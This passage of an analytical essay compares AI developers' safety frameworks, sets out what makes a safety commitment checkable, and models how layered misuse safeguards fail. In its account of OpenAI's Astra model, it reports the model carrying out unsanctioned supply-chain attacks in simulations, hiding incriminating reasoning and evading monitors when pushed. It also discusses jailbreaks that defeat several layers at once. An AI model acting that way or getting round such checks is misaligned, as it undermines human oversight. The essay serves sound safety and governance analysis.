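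That difficulty matters more than it used to, because the threshold now controls Anthropic's remaining promises to delay. There are two:

- If Anthropic has, or is about to have, a model that crosses the research threshold, and clear evidence shows that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise ends if it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
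- If strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument for its safety, Anthropic will match or exceed their overall protection, and will delay until it does.

Neither promise applies when several companies are close together and one of them has weak protections, a situation Anthropic considers likely enough to prepare for. The promises also don't apply to a model that could help design a new pathogen but could not automate research. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" a pause in other cases, and version 3.1 added an explicit statement that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks it should, which it could always do regardless of the policy.

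In place of the old requirement, Anthropic publishes Risk Reports every three to six months. In each report, it must assess the risk that remains after protections, discuss whether it is meeting its own recommendations for the industry, and explain why the benefits justify the risk. Missing a target therefore leads to an explanation but only sometimes to a delay.

### OpenAI's levels and its claims about misuse

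OpenAI uses two danger levels for models that could contribute to severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A High model significantly increases an existing risk of such harm, for instance by helping someone with basic technical training to make a known biological weapon. A Critical model creates a new kind of threat, for instance by enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous new pathogen.

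At the High level, OpenAI requires security controls for all three subjects. For biology and chemistry, it also requires safeguards against misuse before external release. For cybersecurity, it adds safeguards against a misaligned model before large-scale use inside the company, because a model skilled at hacking could disable the monitoring and sandboxes that protect against other dangers. For self-improvement, the table of requirements lists only security controls.

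To show that its safeguards against misuse are good enough, OpenAI has to cover every plausible known route to severe harm with at least one of three claims. **Robustness** means that malicious users cannot get the dangerous help, because the model refuses and resists jailbreaks. Evidence includes how much effort attackers need and what bug bounty participants find. **Usage monitoring** means that the model may sometimes help, but people and software stop the user before the harm reaches an unacceptable scale. OpenAI would support this claim with tests of how much misuse its monitors catch, how fast its staff respond and how long they take to fix a known jailbreak. **Trust-based access** means that the people who can use the capability will not use it to cause severe harm. The evidence for this claim is thinner and comes mainly from widening access gradually while watching for abuse.

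These claims are useful because each requires different evidence. A company that relies on monitoring has to show that it acts quickly, and a high refusal rate would not show that. But OpenAI does not set numerical requirements in advance. It says monitoring has to work "within an acceptable time frame" without defining how long that is. The company chooses how to measure each safeguard, and the threshold it must reach, when it plans a deployment.

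*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary, objects that the sections on safeguards don't specify a level of assurance, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment". This is a fair criticism of the published text. OpenAI's internal reports could contain exact limits, but nothing in the framework stops the company from choosing those limits after seeing how well the safeguards perform.

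The framework is similarly flexible about who decides. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone they choose, makes the decision and can decide without the group. The board can reverse the decision, and one of its committees can review it. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how it meets new legal requirements, but kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation for managing the most serious risks.

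### Google DeepMind's pairing with RAND levels

Google DeepMind defines "critical capability levels", at which a model could cause severe harm without safeguards. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) announced the third version of the company's framework, which covers more kinds of risk than the second.

Google DeepMind's framework pairs dangerous abilities with RAND's security levels. The September 2025 version recommends security of roughly SL2 for models that could substantially help with mass-casualty weapons, major cyberattacks or harmful manipulation. It recommends SL3 for models that greatly accelerate AI research, and SL4 for models that could fully automate the work of a research team. An outsider who knows which of these abilities a model has can therefore look up how well its weights should be protected, which neither Anthropic's plans for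 itself nor OpenAI's framework allows.

The pairing also makes the choices easy to criticise. Google DeepMind pairs models that help with weapons with SL2, but RAND assigns the groups most likely to want such a model, terrorist groups and criminal syndicates, to SL3. SL2 could be defended on the grounds that groups with few resources are poor at stealing weights and would find it easier to jailbreak the public service, but a more capable thief could sell or publish the weights. The higher levels for research models make more sense, since states and rival companies would have strong reasons to steal them.

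Google DeepMind's framework specifies containment as an outcome, a RAND level, but that level covers only theft. For public release, the framework instead requires evidence in the form of a safety case. The company develops and tests safeguards, then releases the model only after an internal body accepts the argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. Since the framework's third version, the company has also applied this kind of review to large-scale internal use of models that reach its research levels.

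Other large developers' 2025 frameworks differed most in what would happen if protections fell short. Microsoft promised to pause development and deployment if it found a risk it could not sufficiently mitigate. Amazon promised not to deploy a model above its thresholds without appropriate safeguards, which left it free to continue development. Meta said it would stop developing a model that reached its highest risk level, but it promised to prevent theft only as far as was technically feasible and commercially practicable. A company could use that limit to reject almost any expensive measure.

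xAI was unusual in setting a number. It aimed for its model to answer fewer than one in twenty restricted questions before deployment. This is much easier to check than "appropriate safeguards", but, as with any attack success rate, the result depends on which questions the tester asks and how hard the tester tries.

### When rivals lack the same protections

Several frameworks let a developer relax its measures if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without them. The usual justification is marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what other available models and tools already pose. If criminals can get the same help from a competitor's unprotected model, strict safeguards on one company's model may inconvenience its customers without preventing much harm.

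OpenAI can lower its requirements only after it has rigorously confirmed that another developer has released a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's. The last condition is easy to meet when the other developer has almost no safeguards. How far OpenAI can lower its requirements therefore depends mainly on the condition on overall risk, and OpenAI itself judges whether that condition is met.

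That judgement is difficult because decisions that each seem reasonable can add up to an unreasonable risk. To use invented figures, suppose an unprotected model already creates a 5% yearly risk of catastrophe, and another developer would add half a percentage point by relaxing its safeguards. Half a point may look small by comparison, but if six developers reason this way, together they raise the yearly risk from 5% to 8%.

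Anthropic's 2024 policy had a similar exception in a footnote, under which Anthropic might lower its own requirements if another developer passed a capability threshold without equivalent measures. Google DeepMind describes some of its measures as recommendations for the whole industry, and its adoption of them may depend on whether others adopt similar ones.

People disagreed about how conditional these promises were meant to be. A LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* quotes suggested wording for an "escape clause" that would let a developer stop complying if someone not bound by the commitments came close to building a more capable model. One participant was comfortable with that idea but recalled that Anthropic employees had not described their own policy that way. The difference matters to anyone who relied on the promises, such as an employee deciding where to work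 or a lawmaker deciding whether regulation was urgent.

Anthropic's 2026 policy goes further than the old footnote, which made strong protections the rule but said a reckless rival could justify an exception. Anthropic now reserves its strongest promises for situations in which it has a clear lead or its competitors are also careful. It argues that if careful companies paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace of development, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research at the frontier. This could be true, but every company can make the same argument, and most would be wrong to consider themselves the careful one.

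Anthropic has added some procedural checks. If it relies heavily on marginal risk to justify going ahead, both its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects much of the board, must explicitly approve the Risk Report. If it judges industry-wide risk to be high, it must also compare its protections with competitors' and describe what it has done to encourage regulation. It has promised to acknowledge when its models pose a significant absolute risk, even if their marginal contribution is small, so readers can at least see the full risk it has decided to accept.

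### What happened when a model reached "Critical"

OpenAI's framework had its first serious test in August 2026. The company had defined the Critical level for cybersecurity fairly concretely in April 2025. A model reaches this level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal.

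OpenAI had written much less about the protections such a model would need. For all three subjects, it promised to halt further development until it had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet "a Critical standard". It expected to update the framework before any model reached that level.

OpenAI's model Astra arrived before the company had revised its framework. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it had concluded the night before that it could not rule out Critical ability in Astra. It tightened isolation, monitoring and the protection of Astra's weights, and paused internal work with the model that did not yet meet the new controls. Eleven days later, OpenAI still described the revision of its framework as future work.

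Whether OpenAI kept its promise depends on what counts as a standard. On a strict reading, OpenAI should have stopped all development of Astra until it had written down its requirements for Critical models in general. On a looser reading, the controls of 7 August supplied the standard, and any work that met them could continue. The wording allows the looser reading because OpenAI had never said what a standard must contain or who must approve it.

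The promise still seems to have had some effect. OpenAI acted before it was certain of the rating, and it stopped work that did not meet the new controls. It is hard to estimate how much the framework delayed work, because the two-week pause in reinforcement learning followed the Hugging Face incident, in which Astra played no part. Many of the new controls also came from that incident, and it is largely why OpenAI was better prepared for a Critical model than its framework required.

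On 28 August, OpenAI restarted its largest training run, and on 1 September it confirmed the Critical rating. In expert-led tests, Astra had found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and turned them into working attacks. The company now said that safeguards for such a model had to address both malicious users and unauthorised actions by the model itself, during development as well as after release. OpenAI also describes encrypting saved versions of the model, requiring a version to pass alignment tests before internal use, and restricting use by staff for an initial period. It released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after its first warning.

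OpenAI decided that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm", which is the same test it applies to High models. The measures were considerably stronger, but the company did not publish a separate figure for how well a Critical model must resist jailbreaks or how much misuse its monitors must catch. The framework specified a clear trigger and a default response, but not the standard for resuming work, which OpenAI had to settle under commercial pressure.

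Two tests for unauthorised actions suggest that Astra's good behaviour does not carry over reliably from one setting to another. OpenAI built a test from the hardest tasks involved in the Hugging Face incident and added tempting opportunities to attack the surrounding systems instead of doing the work. Without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack them in 56% of runs, and Astra never did. But on 28 September, UK AISI reported that in its own simulations Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which reach a target through software or services it relies on, more often than earlier OpenAI models. Both results can be correct because the tests used different situations. OpenAI had already cautioned, in a note added to its system card on 9 September, that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

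Monitoring is supposed to catch what alignment misses, but it was harder with Astra than with Sol. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra can control its written reasoning better than Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. OpenAI found no sign of messages hidden in ordinary-looking text, and Astra evaded the monitors only when testers pushed it to. But OpenAI's framework did not require monitoring to be at least as reliable as before, which a standard for Critical models might reasonably have done.

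Outside evidence on the rating itself came in December. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a test on the hardest simulated company network the institute had built. Both Astra models broke into the network in every completed run without human help, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. In April, the institute had reported the first model to complete its simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network. The new network was much harder. According to the institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the new network's design had gone through a security review and nobody had deliberately left a way in.

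Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts to hack a simulated network. The fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing. No security team defended the network, and a setup error gave the models a head start, so the result does not show that Astra could break into any real company. It still strongly supports OpenAI's decision to treat the model as Critical.

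The institute switched off Astra's cyber safeguards for the test, so the result is closer to a measurement of what someone could do with stolen weights, and it is no evidence of how well those safeguards work for the public. Strong containment is therefore especially important for this model. In its August and September announcements, OpenAI described encryption and tighter access controls for Astra's weights, but it did not name the class of attacker those protections should stop.

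## What makes a planned measure clear enough to be checked?

A planned measure is clear enough to check if informed outsiders with the same facts would agree on whether the developer had carried it out. OpenAI named no attacker in its plans for protecting Astra's weights, so two security experts could inspect the same servers and disagree about whether the company had protected them well enough. One might have a criminal gang in mind, and the other a foreign intelligence agency. A measure can also be clear but weak, such as a promise to lock the office every night.

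### Existing rubrics

*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposes seven criteria, with 21 more specific indicators, for grading a whole framework from A to F. Credibility and robustness are about whether the framework would keep risk acceptable if the company followed it. Feasibility, compliance and empowerment (whether the responsible staff have the resources and independence they need) are about whether the company will follow it. Transparency and external scrutiny are about whether outsiders can tell if both are true.

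Clarity is one of the indicators for transparency in Alaga and colleagues' grading rubric. They worry that two people could read an imprecise commitment and disagree about what the developer has promised. They want precise, consistent wording, reasons for the main choices, and enough detail for a third party to carry out the framework independently, much as scientists describe an experiment so that others can repeat it. But they concede that graders may score the same text differently, and the rubric contains no sample commitments, which makes it more useful for finding a weak framework than for writing a good one.

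One of the nine criteria Titus sets out in the Federation of American Scientists' *Scaling AI Safely* (2024) is that developers commit in advance to particular protections for each risk threshold. He wants the commitments to be as specific as possible, with some room for judgement. His main reason is that protections cost money, so a developer has an incentive to interpret an ambiguous promise in the cheapest way.

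Stelling and colleagues apply a stricter test to individual measures. They want developers to define containment and deployment measures precisely for every control target, to show before a model crosses the capability threshold that the measures will meet the target, and to have outsiders verify this. The aim is to make the company's response predictable, "leaving as little to discretion as possible". *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) compares five companies' frameworks with international risk-management standards and reaches similar conclusions. It recommends that developers specify which protections apply at each level of risk, and why.

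Taken together, these proposals imply that a complete specification has ten parts.

### The ten parts of a specification

The **trigger** is the event that makes a measure compulsory. Google DeepMind's second framework included a threshold for models "substantially accelerating" AI progress and gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 pace as an example. Stelling and colleagues note that the third version refers only to "historical rates", so readers could disagree about whether a 50% speed-up counts. A trigger can also come too late. OpenAI's 2023 framework defined its Critical level for autonomy partly by a model's ability to copy itself out of the company despite the security in place at the time. Titus objects that such a model could, by definition, escape whatever protections the company then applied.

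A developer has to settle the **threat and attacker** before it can choose sensible protections. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025) quotes the European Union's code of practice, under which developers first define a security goal that specifies the attackers, then implement measures that meet it. Disk encryption protects data from a burglar who steals the disk, but not from an administrator who has the key, so whether it is adequate depends on which of them the company is worried about.

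The **measure itself** should be specific enough that an inspector could look for it. Amazon named its encryption standard and the certification of its key-management system, whereas xAI wrote that it had "implemented appropriate information security standards", so an inspector would have to ask which ones. Lists of examples are little better. Google DeepMind described deployment measures that its response "may include", which does not commit it to any of them.

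**Coverage** means the models, users and copies of the weights that the measure applies to, and any exemptions. OpenAI's monitors were not running on the tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in, so a developer that promises to "monitor our frontier models" should say whether that includes research models with reduced safeguards. If trusted customers can get help that others cannot, the developer should also say who qualifies and which protections still apply to them.

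A **measurable target** defines how well the measure has to work. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) notes a lack of numerical thresholds and quotes Anthropic's aim to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". A company that could stop 60% of attackers might claim to have met this aim, and critics could reasonably disagree.

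A numerical target for a safeguard means little unless the specification also says **how the safeguard will be tested and by whom**, because weak attacks make any safeguard look strong. The specification should state how much time, skill and access the testers have, which version of the model they attack, how the company chooses them and what makes them independent. A company can also easily drop a promise of outside testing when it revises its policy. Stelling and colleagues found that xAI committed to outside testing of its safeguards in February 2025 and had dropped the commitment by August.

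Many companies avoid setting a **date** by promising to "develop" a measure, which they could spend years doing without breaking the promise. The deadline could be an event, such as when employees first use a model. Protections that may weaken over time also need a date for retesting. Naver promised to repeat its capability tests every three months or whenever performance rises sixfold, and a developer could set a similar schedule for its safeguards.

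The wording should also show how firm the promise is. One version of *Safety Security Framework*, a sample policy from METR, states that independent verification "is required for high-stakes determinations". The corresponding line in the August 2025 version is "Independent external assessment may inform decisions", which a company could comply with without ever consulting an outsider. xAI made a similar change in its own framework, replacing a commitment to notify law enforcement immediately with "we may notify". Optional wording is fine for a plan, as long as nobody presents the plan as a commitment.

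The **consequence of failure** is what the developer must do if it misses the target. Ziosi and colleagues recommend setting the options in advance, such as proceeding, strengthening the protections, withholding release or stopping development, and specifying which results lead to each. Otherwise a missed target leads only to a discussion, probably when the pressure to release is greatest. Stelling and colleagues also want a procedure for withdrawing a model that people are already using.

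Finally, a **record of changes** lets outsiders see whether a promise has become weaker. The change log in Anthropic's current policy goes back to September 2023. When Anthropic narrowed its security standard in May 2025, it recorded that the standard had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", so anyone could see what had changed. Google DeepMind's third framework replaced the names of three internal review councils with "appropriate governance function". Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for this change. Without one, outsiders cannot easily tell whether a company has learned something or lowered its standards.

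### Two vague promises, rewritten

A developer that promises to prevent theft by "implementing robust security controls" has named a broad kind of measure but almost nothing else. The company could call nearly any controls robust, and only a theft of the weights would disprove it. METR's August 2025 sample similarly requires security measures that "must be robust". The other version requires at least RAND's SL3 goals, which readers can look up.

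Suppose the developer also promises to "apply appropriate safeguards to reduce misuse to moderate levels". This example is invented, but Stelling and colleagues found the phrase "moderate levels" in Meta's framework. Readers cannot tell which misuse the promise covers, what level counts as moderate, whether it applies to people who use the model through another company's app, or what happens if misuse stays high.

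The table rewrites both promises. These are illustrations, and most of the figures are invented.

| Part | Illustration: preventing theft of the weights | Illustration: preventing help with biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A model scores 60% or more on Cybench, or the company plans a training run larger than that of any model it has tested and found below 60% | The company plans to let staff or customers use a model, unless a controlled trial has ruled out, with 95% confidence, that the model doubles novices' scores on a set planning task |
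| Threat and attacker | Criminals, terrorists, industrial spies and disgruntled staff, acting without a state's help | People without specialist training who use their own or stolen accounts |
| Measure | Every SL3 measure in RAND's 2024 report; the auditor must approve any substitute in advance | Refusal training, classifiers on requests and answers, and account monitoring |
| Coverage | Every copy of the weights, including backups and suppliers' copies, with no exemptions | All staff and customers, including users of other companies' products; researchers approved by a named outside panel are exempt from refusals but not from monitoring |
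| Target | No SL3 measure is missing, and attackers fail to remove a marked dummy file that has the same protection as the weights | Testers find no universal jailbreak in 200 hours of expert work, and the model refuses at most 2% of a set of legitimate biology questions |
| Test and tester | A security firm with no other business with the company inspects the systems; five of its staff then attack them for six weeks, starting with an ordinary employee's access | A government institute chooses the testers and questions, and tests the version that users will get; a jailbreak is universal if it gets correct, detailed answers to eight of ten forbidden questions |
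| Date | Before the planned run starts or, for an existing model, by the day of the score; retest every year | Before staff or customers use the model; retest every six months |
| Firmness | Binding, and no executive can waive it | Binding, and no executive can waive it |
| Consequence of failure | The run does not start; an existing model goes offline, with its weights in encrypted storage, until the company passes | The company does not release the model; if the model fails a retest, the company withdraws it within 72 hours until it passes |
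| Record of changes | The company publishes the old wording, the new wording and its reasons 30 days before a change takes effect | The same |

To check the promise about theft, an outsider would need the Cybench scores, the size and starting date of the training run, and the auditor's report. Someone must still judge, for example, whether a substitute is as good as the measure it replaces, but the promise specifies who does this and when. Two readers should agree on whether the company kept its promise, even if they disagree about whether 60% is a sensible threshold or whether the company should also defend against states.

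The trigger includes the size of the planned run because the protections need to work before a dangerous model exists. It also includes the scores of existing models because better training methods can improve a model without a larger run. In the deployment example, an inconclusive trial counts against the developer. Without this rule, a company with ambiguous results, such as those Anthropic got from its biology trial, could argue about the trigger indefinitely.

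Both rewrites are far longer than the originals, but Alaga and colleagues want commitments to be as short as possible. A developer could keep its main policy brief and put the specifications in an annex, provided the annex is equally binding and its changes are recorded in the same way.

### Precision and flexibility

A serious objection to writing detailed rules early is that a company may get some of them wrong. Anthropic loosened its policy mainly because of competition, but GovAI reports that the company also considers it "overly rigid" to specify measures beyond the next capability level. Ziosi and colleagues note that the International Organization for Standardization reviews its standards every five years, and a list of safeguards from five years ago would predate ChatGPT.

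The objection is stronger against fixing methods far in advance than against fixing a target, a tester and a deadline for the next model, because the developer can still switch to better methods. In the theft example, the auditor can approve substitutes for this reason. If the target proves wrong, the developer can revise it and publish its reasons.

Anthropic's change went further than postponing detail. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, now considers the strategy of specific commitments a mistake and prefers aspirational goals. Karnofsky writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the original policies were meant as "forcing functions". Companies would work hard on protections because falling short would be embarrassing, even if the commitments were not ironclad. A non-binding goal could plausibly be useful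 in this way, but this depends on precision, because a company has little reason to be embarrassed about missing a standard if nobody can tell that it has.

A measure is also easier to check when everyone knows whether a statement is a goal or a promise. People disputed this about Anthropic's old policy. Stelling and colleagues distinguish between frameworks that help a company learn and frameworks that let outsiders hold it to account, and they accept that flexible wording may suit the first purpose. A company could serve both purposes by writing binding specifications for the models it is about to build and looser plans for later ones.

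Precise promises have disadvantages that vague ones avoid. GovAI reports that some people lost trust in Anthropic's commitments after the revision, whereas a company with vaguer promises could have changed its plans without anyone noticing. California can also fine developers up to $1 million for each violation of their own frameworks, although Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what counts as a violation. A company that writes clearly therefore takes a legal risk that its vaguer rivals do not. Critics could reduce this disadvantage by treating vagueness more harshly than an openly explained revision, but requiring the same detail from every developer would probably help more.

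Anthropic also argues, as GovAI explains it, that the old policy gave the company an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because crossing one could have required very expensive protections or even a pause. A precise threshold can strengthen this incentive. In the theft example, a model may have to go offline if it scores 60% but can stay in use at 59%, so a company might stop looking for ways to get better performance out of its model once it reached 59%.

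A company can still avoid expensive protections when a threshold is vague, because if it decides for itself what counts as "meaningful" help, it can decide that its model gives none. It would be better to have outsiders run the tests, treat inconclusive results as crossing the threshold, and spread the protections over several thresholds so that no single one is so expensive to cross. The rule for inconclusive results will sometimes make companies pay for protections their models don't need, but that seems better than rewarding them for not finding out whether their models cross the threshold.

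**Secrecy.** Titus accepts that malicious people could exploit full information about a developer's tests and protections. Some details are much more sensitive than others. An attacker would benefit greatly from knowing which patterns set off a monitor or which files are bait. But good encryption works even when attackers know the method, so Amazon probably lost little by naming its encryption standard. Publishing the class of attacker a measure is meant to stop reveals that the company may be unable to stop stronger ones, though a capable intelligence service would probably have guessed this.

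A developer can therefore publish the target and the evidence it requires, and show the sensitive details to reviewers in confidence. In the two illustrations, only the exact set-up of the measures and some of the test material need to be secret, and the other eight parts can be public. Alaga and colleagues describe confidential audits in which independent experts would sign non-disclosure agreements, read internal documents, interview important staff, and carry out or watch safety tests. They also warn that an audit depends on the company's willingness to cooperate and not interfere.

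Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, as GovAI describes it, requires an independent reviewer to examine a Risk Report only if the model is "highly capable", a very high bar, and Anthropic considers the report "significantly redacted". The reviewer then assesses whether the redactions materially change the report's conclusions. This check is useful, but Anthropic has considerable control over whether it happens.

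Confidential review resolves the secrecy objection only if outsiders have good reason to trust the reviewer. They need to know who the reviewer is, who chose and paid the reviewer, what the reviewer had access to, and whether the measure met each part of its target. Ziosi and colleagues want clear rules for redactions, which would limit what a company could hide after a bad result. The reviewer must also be free to publish that result. None of the twelve companies that Stelling and colleagues studied had promised not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings.

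A ten-part checklist may simply reward companies that are good at drafting. Titus worries that developers will "check the boxes" instead of judging whether a model is dangerous. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that their scores measure whether commitments are present, not how good they are. They also suggest that companies outside the frontier may publish ambitious promises more easily because they face less pressure to carry them out.

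Precise wording makes an empty promise easier to expose. If a company promises a yearly audit by an outside firm and has no audit report, it has broken its promise, and nobody needs to debate what "robust" means. But the number of completed parts would be a poor measure of safety, because a developer could complete all ten and still set a weak target, such as requiring only that a jailbreak take ten minutes to find.

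## What shows that a measure is sufficient for the risk?

A target is demanding enough if meeting it keeps the residual risk within the tolerance. A developer can't judge this from the measure alone. A filter that stops 99% of dangerous requests may be enough for an AI that barely helps an attacker, but far too weak for one that can replace a specialist. To connect the filter to the risk, the developer needs a risk model that describes how the harm would happen, including who would attempt it, how often, how much the AI would help them and where the protections would stop them.

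*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) builds on Kaplan and Garrick's 1981 definition of a risk as a scenario, its likelihood and its consequences. A filter's success rate is only one input to the likelihood.

### A worked example

All the figures in this example are invented. A developer fears that people will use its model to attempt an attack with a biological weapon. Its experts expect forty serious attempts a year worldwide. An unrestricted model would make each attempt one percentage point likelier to succeed, so without protections it would add

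40 × 0.01 = 0.4

successful attacks a year, or two every five years. The tolerance is 0.01 a year, or one a century. The protections therefore have to cut the added risk by a factor of forty.

The model has two layers of protection, refusal training and a classifier, and each stops 90% of attempts. If the layers fail independently, 10% of attempts get past the first and 10% of those get past the second, so only 1% get the model's help. The added risk then falls to 0.004 attacks a year.

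There is also a 1% chance each year that someone steals the weights and gives every attacker the unrestricted model. This adds 0.01 × 0.4 = 0.004. The total is about 0.008, which is within the tolerance.

The 1% chance of theft accounts for half of that total. Once the developer has set aside 0.004 of the tolerance for theft, only 0.006 remains for the public service, so no more than about 1.5% of attempts may get past both layers.

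### One flaw that defeats both layers

Suppose instead that in 5% of attempts the attacker uses a disguise that both the model and the classifier mistake for a harmless request. Each layer still stops 90% of attempts overall, so separate tests of the two layers would give the same results as before. In the other 95% of attempts, each layer now fails independently about 5.3% of the time. The share of attempts that get past both is

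0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053² ≈ 0.053.

| | Layers fail independently | One flaw defeats both in 5% of attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts each layer stops | 90% | 90% |
| Attempts that get past both | 1% | 5.3% |
| Added attacks a year through the service | 0.004 | 0.021 |
| Added attacks a year through theft | 0.004 | 0.004 |
| Total | 0.008 | 0.025 |
| Tolerance of 0.01 | Met | Exceeded |

A much rarer flaw would also exceed the tolerance. With these figures, a disguise would do so if it worked in more than about one in 160 attempts.

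Dung and Mai (2025) give a more extreme example in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*. Ten layers that each fail 10% of the time will all fail together once in ten billion cases if their failures are independent, but 10% of the time if they always fail in the same cases. Dung and Mai compared seven AI safety techniques against seven general ways they can fail, and tentatively concluded that the techniques share many of these failures. Their analysis is theoretical and mostly concerns training methods, so it can't be used to estimate how often a particular product's filters fail together.

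They also argue that researchers should often prefer a less reliable technique if it fails in different circumstances from the others. In the worked example, if the developer adds a third layer that stops 95% of attempts but fails against the same disguise, at least 5% of attempts still get through and the total stays at about 0.024. A third layer that stops only 75% of attempts, but whose failures are unrelated to the disguise, lowers the total to about 0.009.

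Several protections can share the same flaw. A developer may train the model's refusals and its classifier on the same examples, so that neither learns to recognise a danger missing from them. An exemption for trusted users may switch off several protections at once, including for someone who takes over a trusted account. Theft of the weights causes the broadest failure, because the thief can run the model without any of the protections that run on the developer's servers.

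An AI model used to check another model may make the same errors. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which examines software that AI models build, defend and test, cites evidence that models' errors become more alike as their capabilities rise, and that a model acting as a judge favours models that resemble it. A developer whose monitor is a version of the model it monitors should therefore not assume that the two will fail independently.

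The developer can look for shared flaws by collecting attacks that have beaten the first layer and trying them on the second. The second layer will stop 90% of these attacks if the layers are independent, but only about 47% with the shared disguise. Thirty such attacks would probably be enough to tell the difference, since about three would get through in the first case and about sixteen in the second. The test therefore takes little work. A developer that reports only a separate success rate for each layer leaves out the most important figure, which is how often the second layer stops attacks that beat the first.

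### What testing can prove

No finite number of tests can show that a safeguard never fails. Testing can only put an upper limit on how often it fails. If a share *p* of attempts get through, the chance that *n* independent trials produce no success is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the largest *p* that is still compatible with such a result at 95% confidence, set this equal to 0.05. The solution is approximately

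*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. Twenty failed attacks show only that the pass rate is below about 15%. To show that it is below the 1.5% allowed in the example, testers need about 200 trials with no successes. If one attack succeeds, they need about 315 trials in total.

This test is hard to pass, even for a developer whose protections are good enough. If the true success rate is 1%, the chance of seeing no successes in 200 trials is only about 13%. The developer would need roughly 3,000 trials to have an 80% chance of showing that the rate is below 1.5%. A much better safeguard would need far fewer trials, so developers have a practical reason to aim well below the limit.

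A developer makes the opposite error by repeating the test until it gets a clean result. A safeguard that lets through 1.5% of attempts has a 5% chance of passing one round of 200 trials, but a 40% chance of passing at least one of ten rounds. The developer should therefore report every round. Trials from before a repair can't be added to those from after it, because the repair changed the safeguard.

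A trial also has to represent a whole attempt. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) defines an attempt as more than two weeks of work by someone with little relevant experience and less than $30,000. Imitating 200 such attempts would take one tester about eight years. Testers can send 200 single prompts in an afternoon, but these would not show how well the safeguard withstands a person who keeps trying.

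### Attackers who adapt

The rule of three relies on two unreliable assumptions, that trials are independent and that testers attack in the same ways as real attackers. Two hundred attempts by one team may all rest on the same few ideas, and so provide much less evidence than 200 attempts by people working independently.

If testers used the shared disguise in 5% of their attempts, as real attackers do, 200 trials would almost certainly expose it. If they never thought of it, they would have a 57% chance of seeing no successes. In that case, they would report a pass rate below 1.5% when the true rate was 5.3%.

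Even the true rate can change after release. The 5% depends partly on attackers, who so far have seldom thought of the disguise. Once somebody publishes it, every attacker can use it, and the pass rate may rise from 5.3% to nearly 100% without any change to the safeguards. So a past average is poor evidence about the future unless the developer also limits how long a known flaw can go unfixed.

In the example, the total stays within the tolerance only if a universal jailbreak is usable for less than roughly two days a year. This assumes that the layers are otherwise independent, and that any attacker who makes an attempt while the jailbreak is public gets full help. The assumption about full help is pessimistic for biological weapons, because an attacker would probably need the model's help for weeks or months. It is more realistic for cyberattacks. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest intrusion into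 a simulated company network took little more than five hours, so someone with a working jailbreak might finish an attack before the developer had confirmed the first report of the flaw.

### Safety cases for misuse safeguards

A safety case combines the risk model, the test results and the plans for responding to new attacks into one argument. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) uses the UK Ministry of Defence's definition, which requires the argument to show that a system is safe "for a given application in a given environment". A safety case for a chatbot would therefore not automatically cover the same model working as an agent with internet access.

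The simplest kind of safety case is an inability case, an argument that the model lacks the dangerous skill. Once a model has the skill, the developer needs a control case, an argument that the safeguards keep people from using it. Clymer and colleagues provide the most detailed published example, for a hypothetical developer whose model could help novices cause large-scale harm if it had no safeguards.

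The developer first has experts write a set of requests that represent what such a novice would need to ask. It then hires attackers to try to get answers. For each attacker, the developer plots the number of requests fulfilled against the time spent evading the safeguards, giving partial credit for partly helpful answers.

Account bans would disrupt this test, so the developer doesn't ban the attackers. It tells them when it would have banned them and adds time to their score. A separate team measures how long it takes to get round the identity checks and open a new account, which determines how much time to add.

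The next step is to convert delay into risk. Suppose an attacker with the unrestricted model makes *Q* requests a day, and that evading the safeguards for *r* requests takes *E*(*r*) extra days. If *p*ᵤ(*t*) is the chance of success after *t* days with the unrestricted model, and *p*ₛ(*t*) the chance with safeguards, then

*p*ₛ(*r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*)) = *p*ᵤ(*r*/*Q*).

The attacker reaches the same chance of success, but later. Someone who needs 90 answers and asks three questions a day would take 30 days with the unrestricted model. If each answer also costs a day of evading safeguards, the work takes 120 days, and many people will have given up before then. Experts estimate how long attackers are willing to continue, as a probability density *f*(*t*). With *a* attempts a year and damage *D* from each success, the yearly risk is

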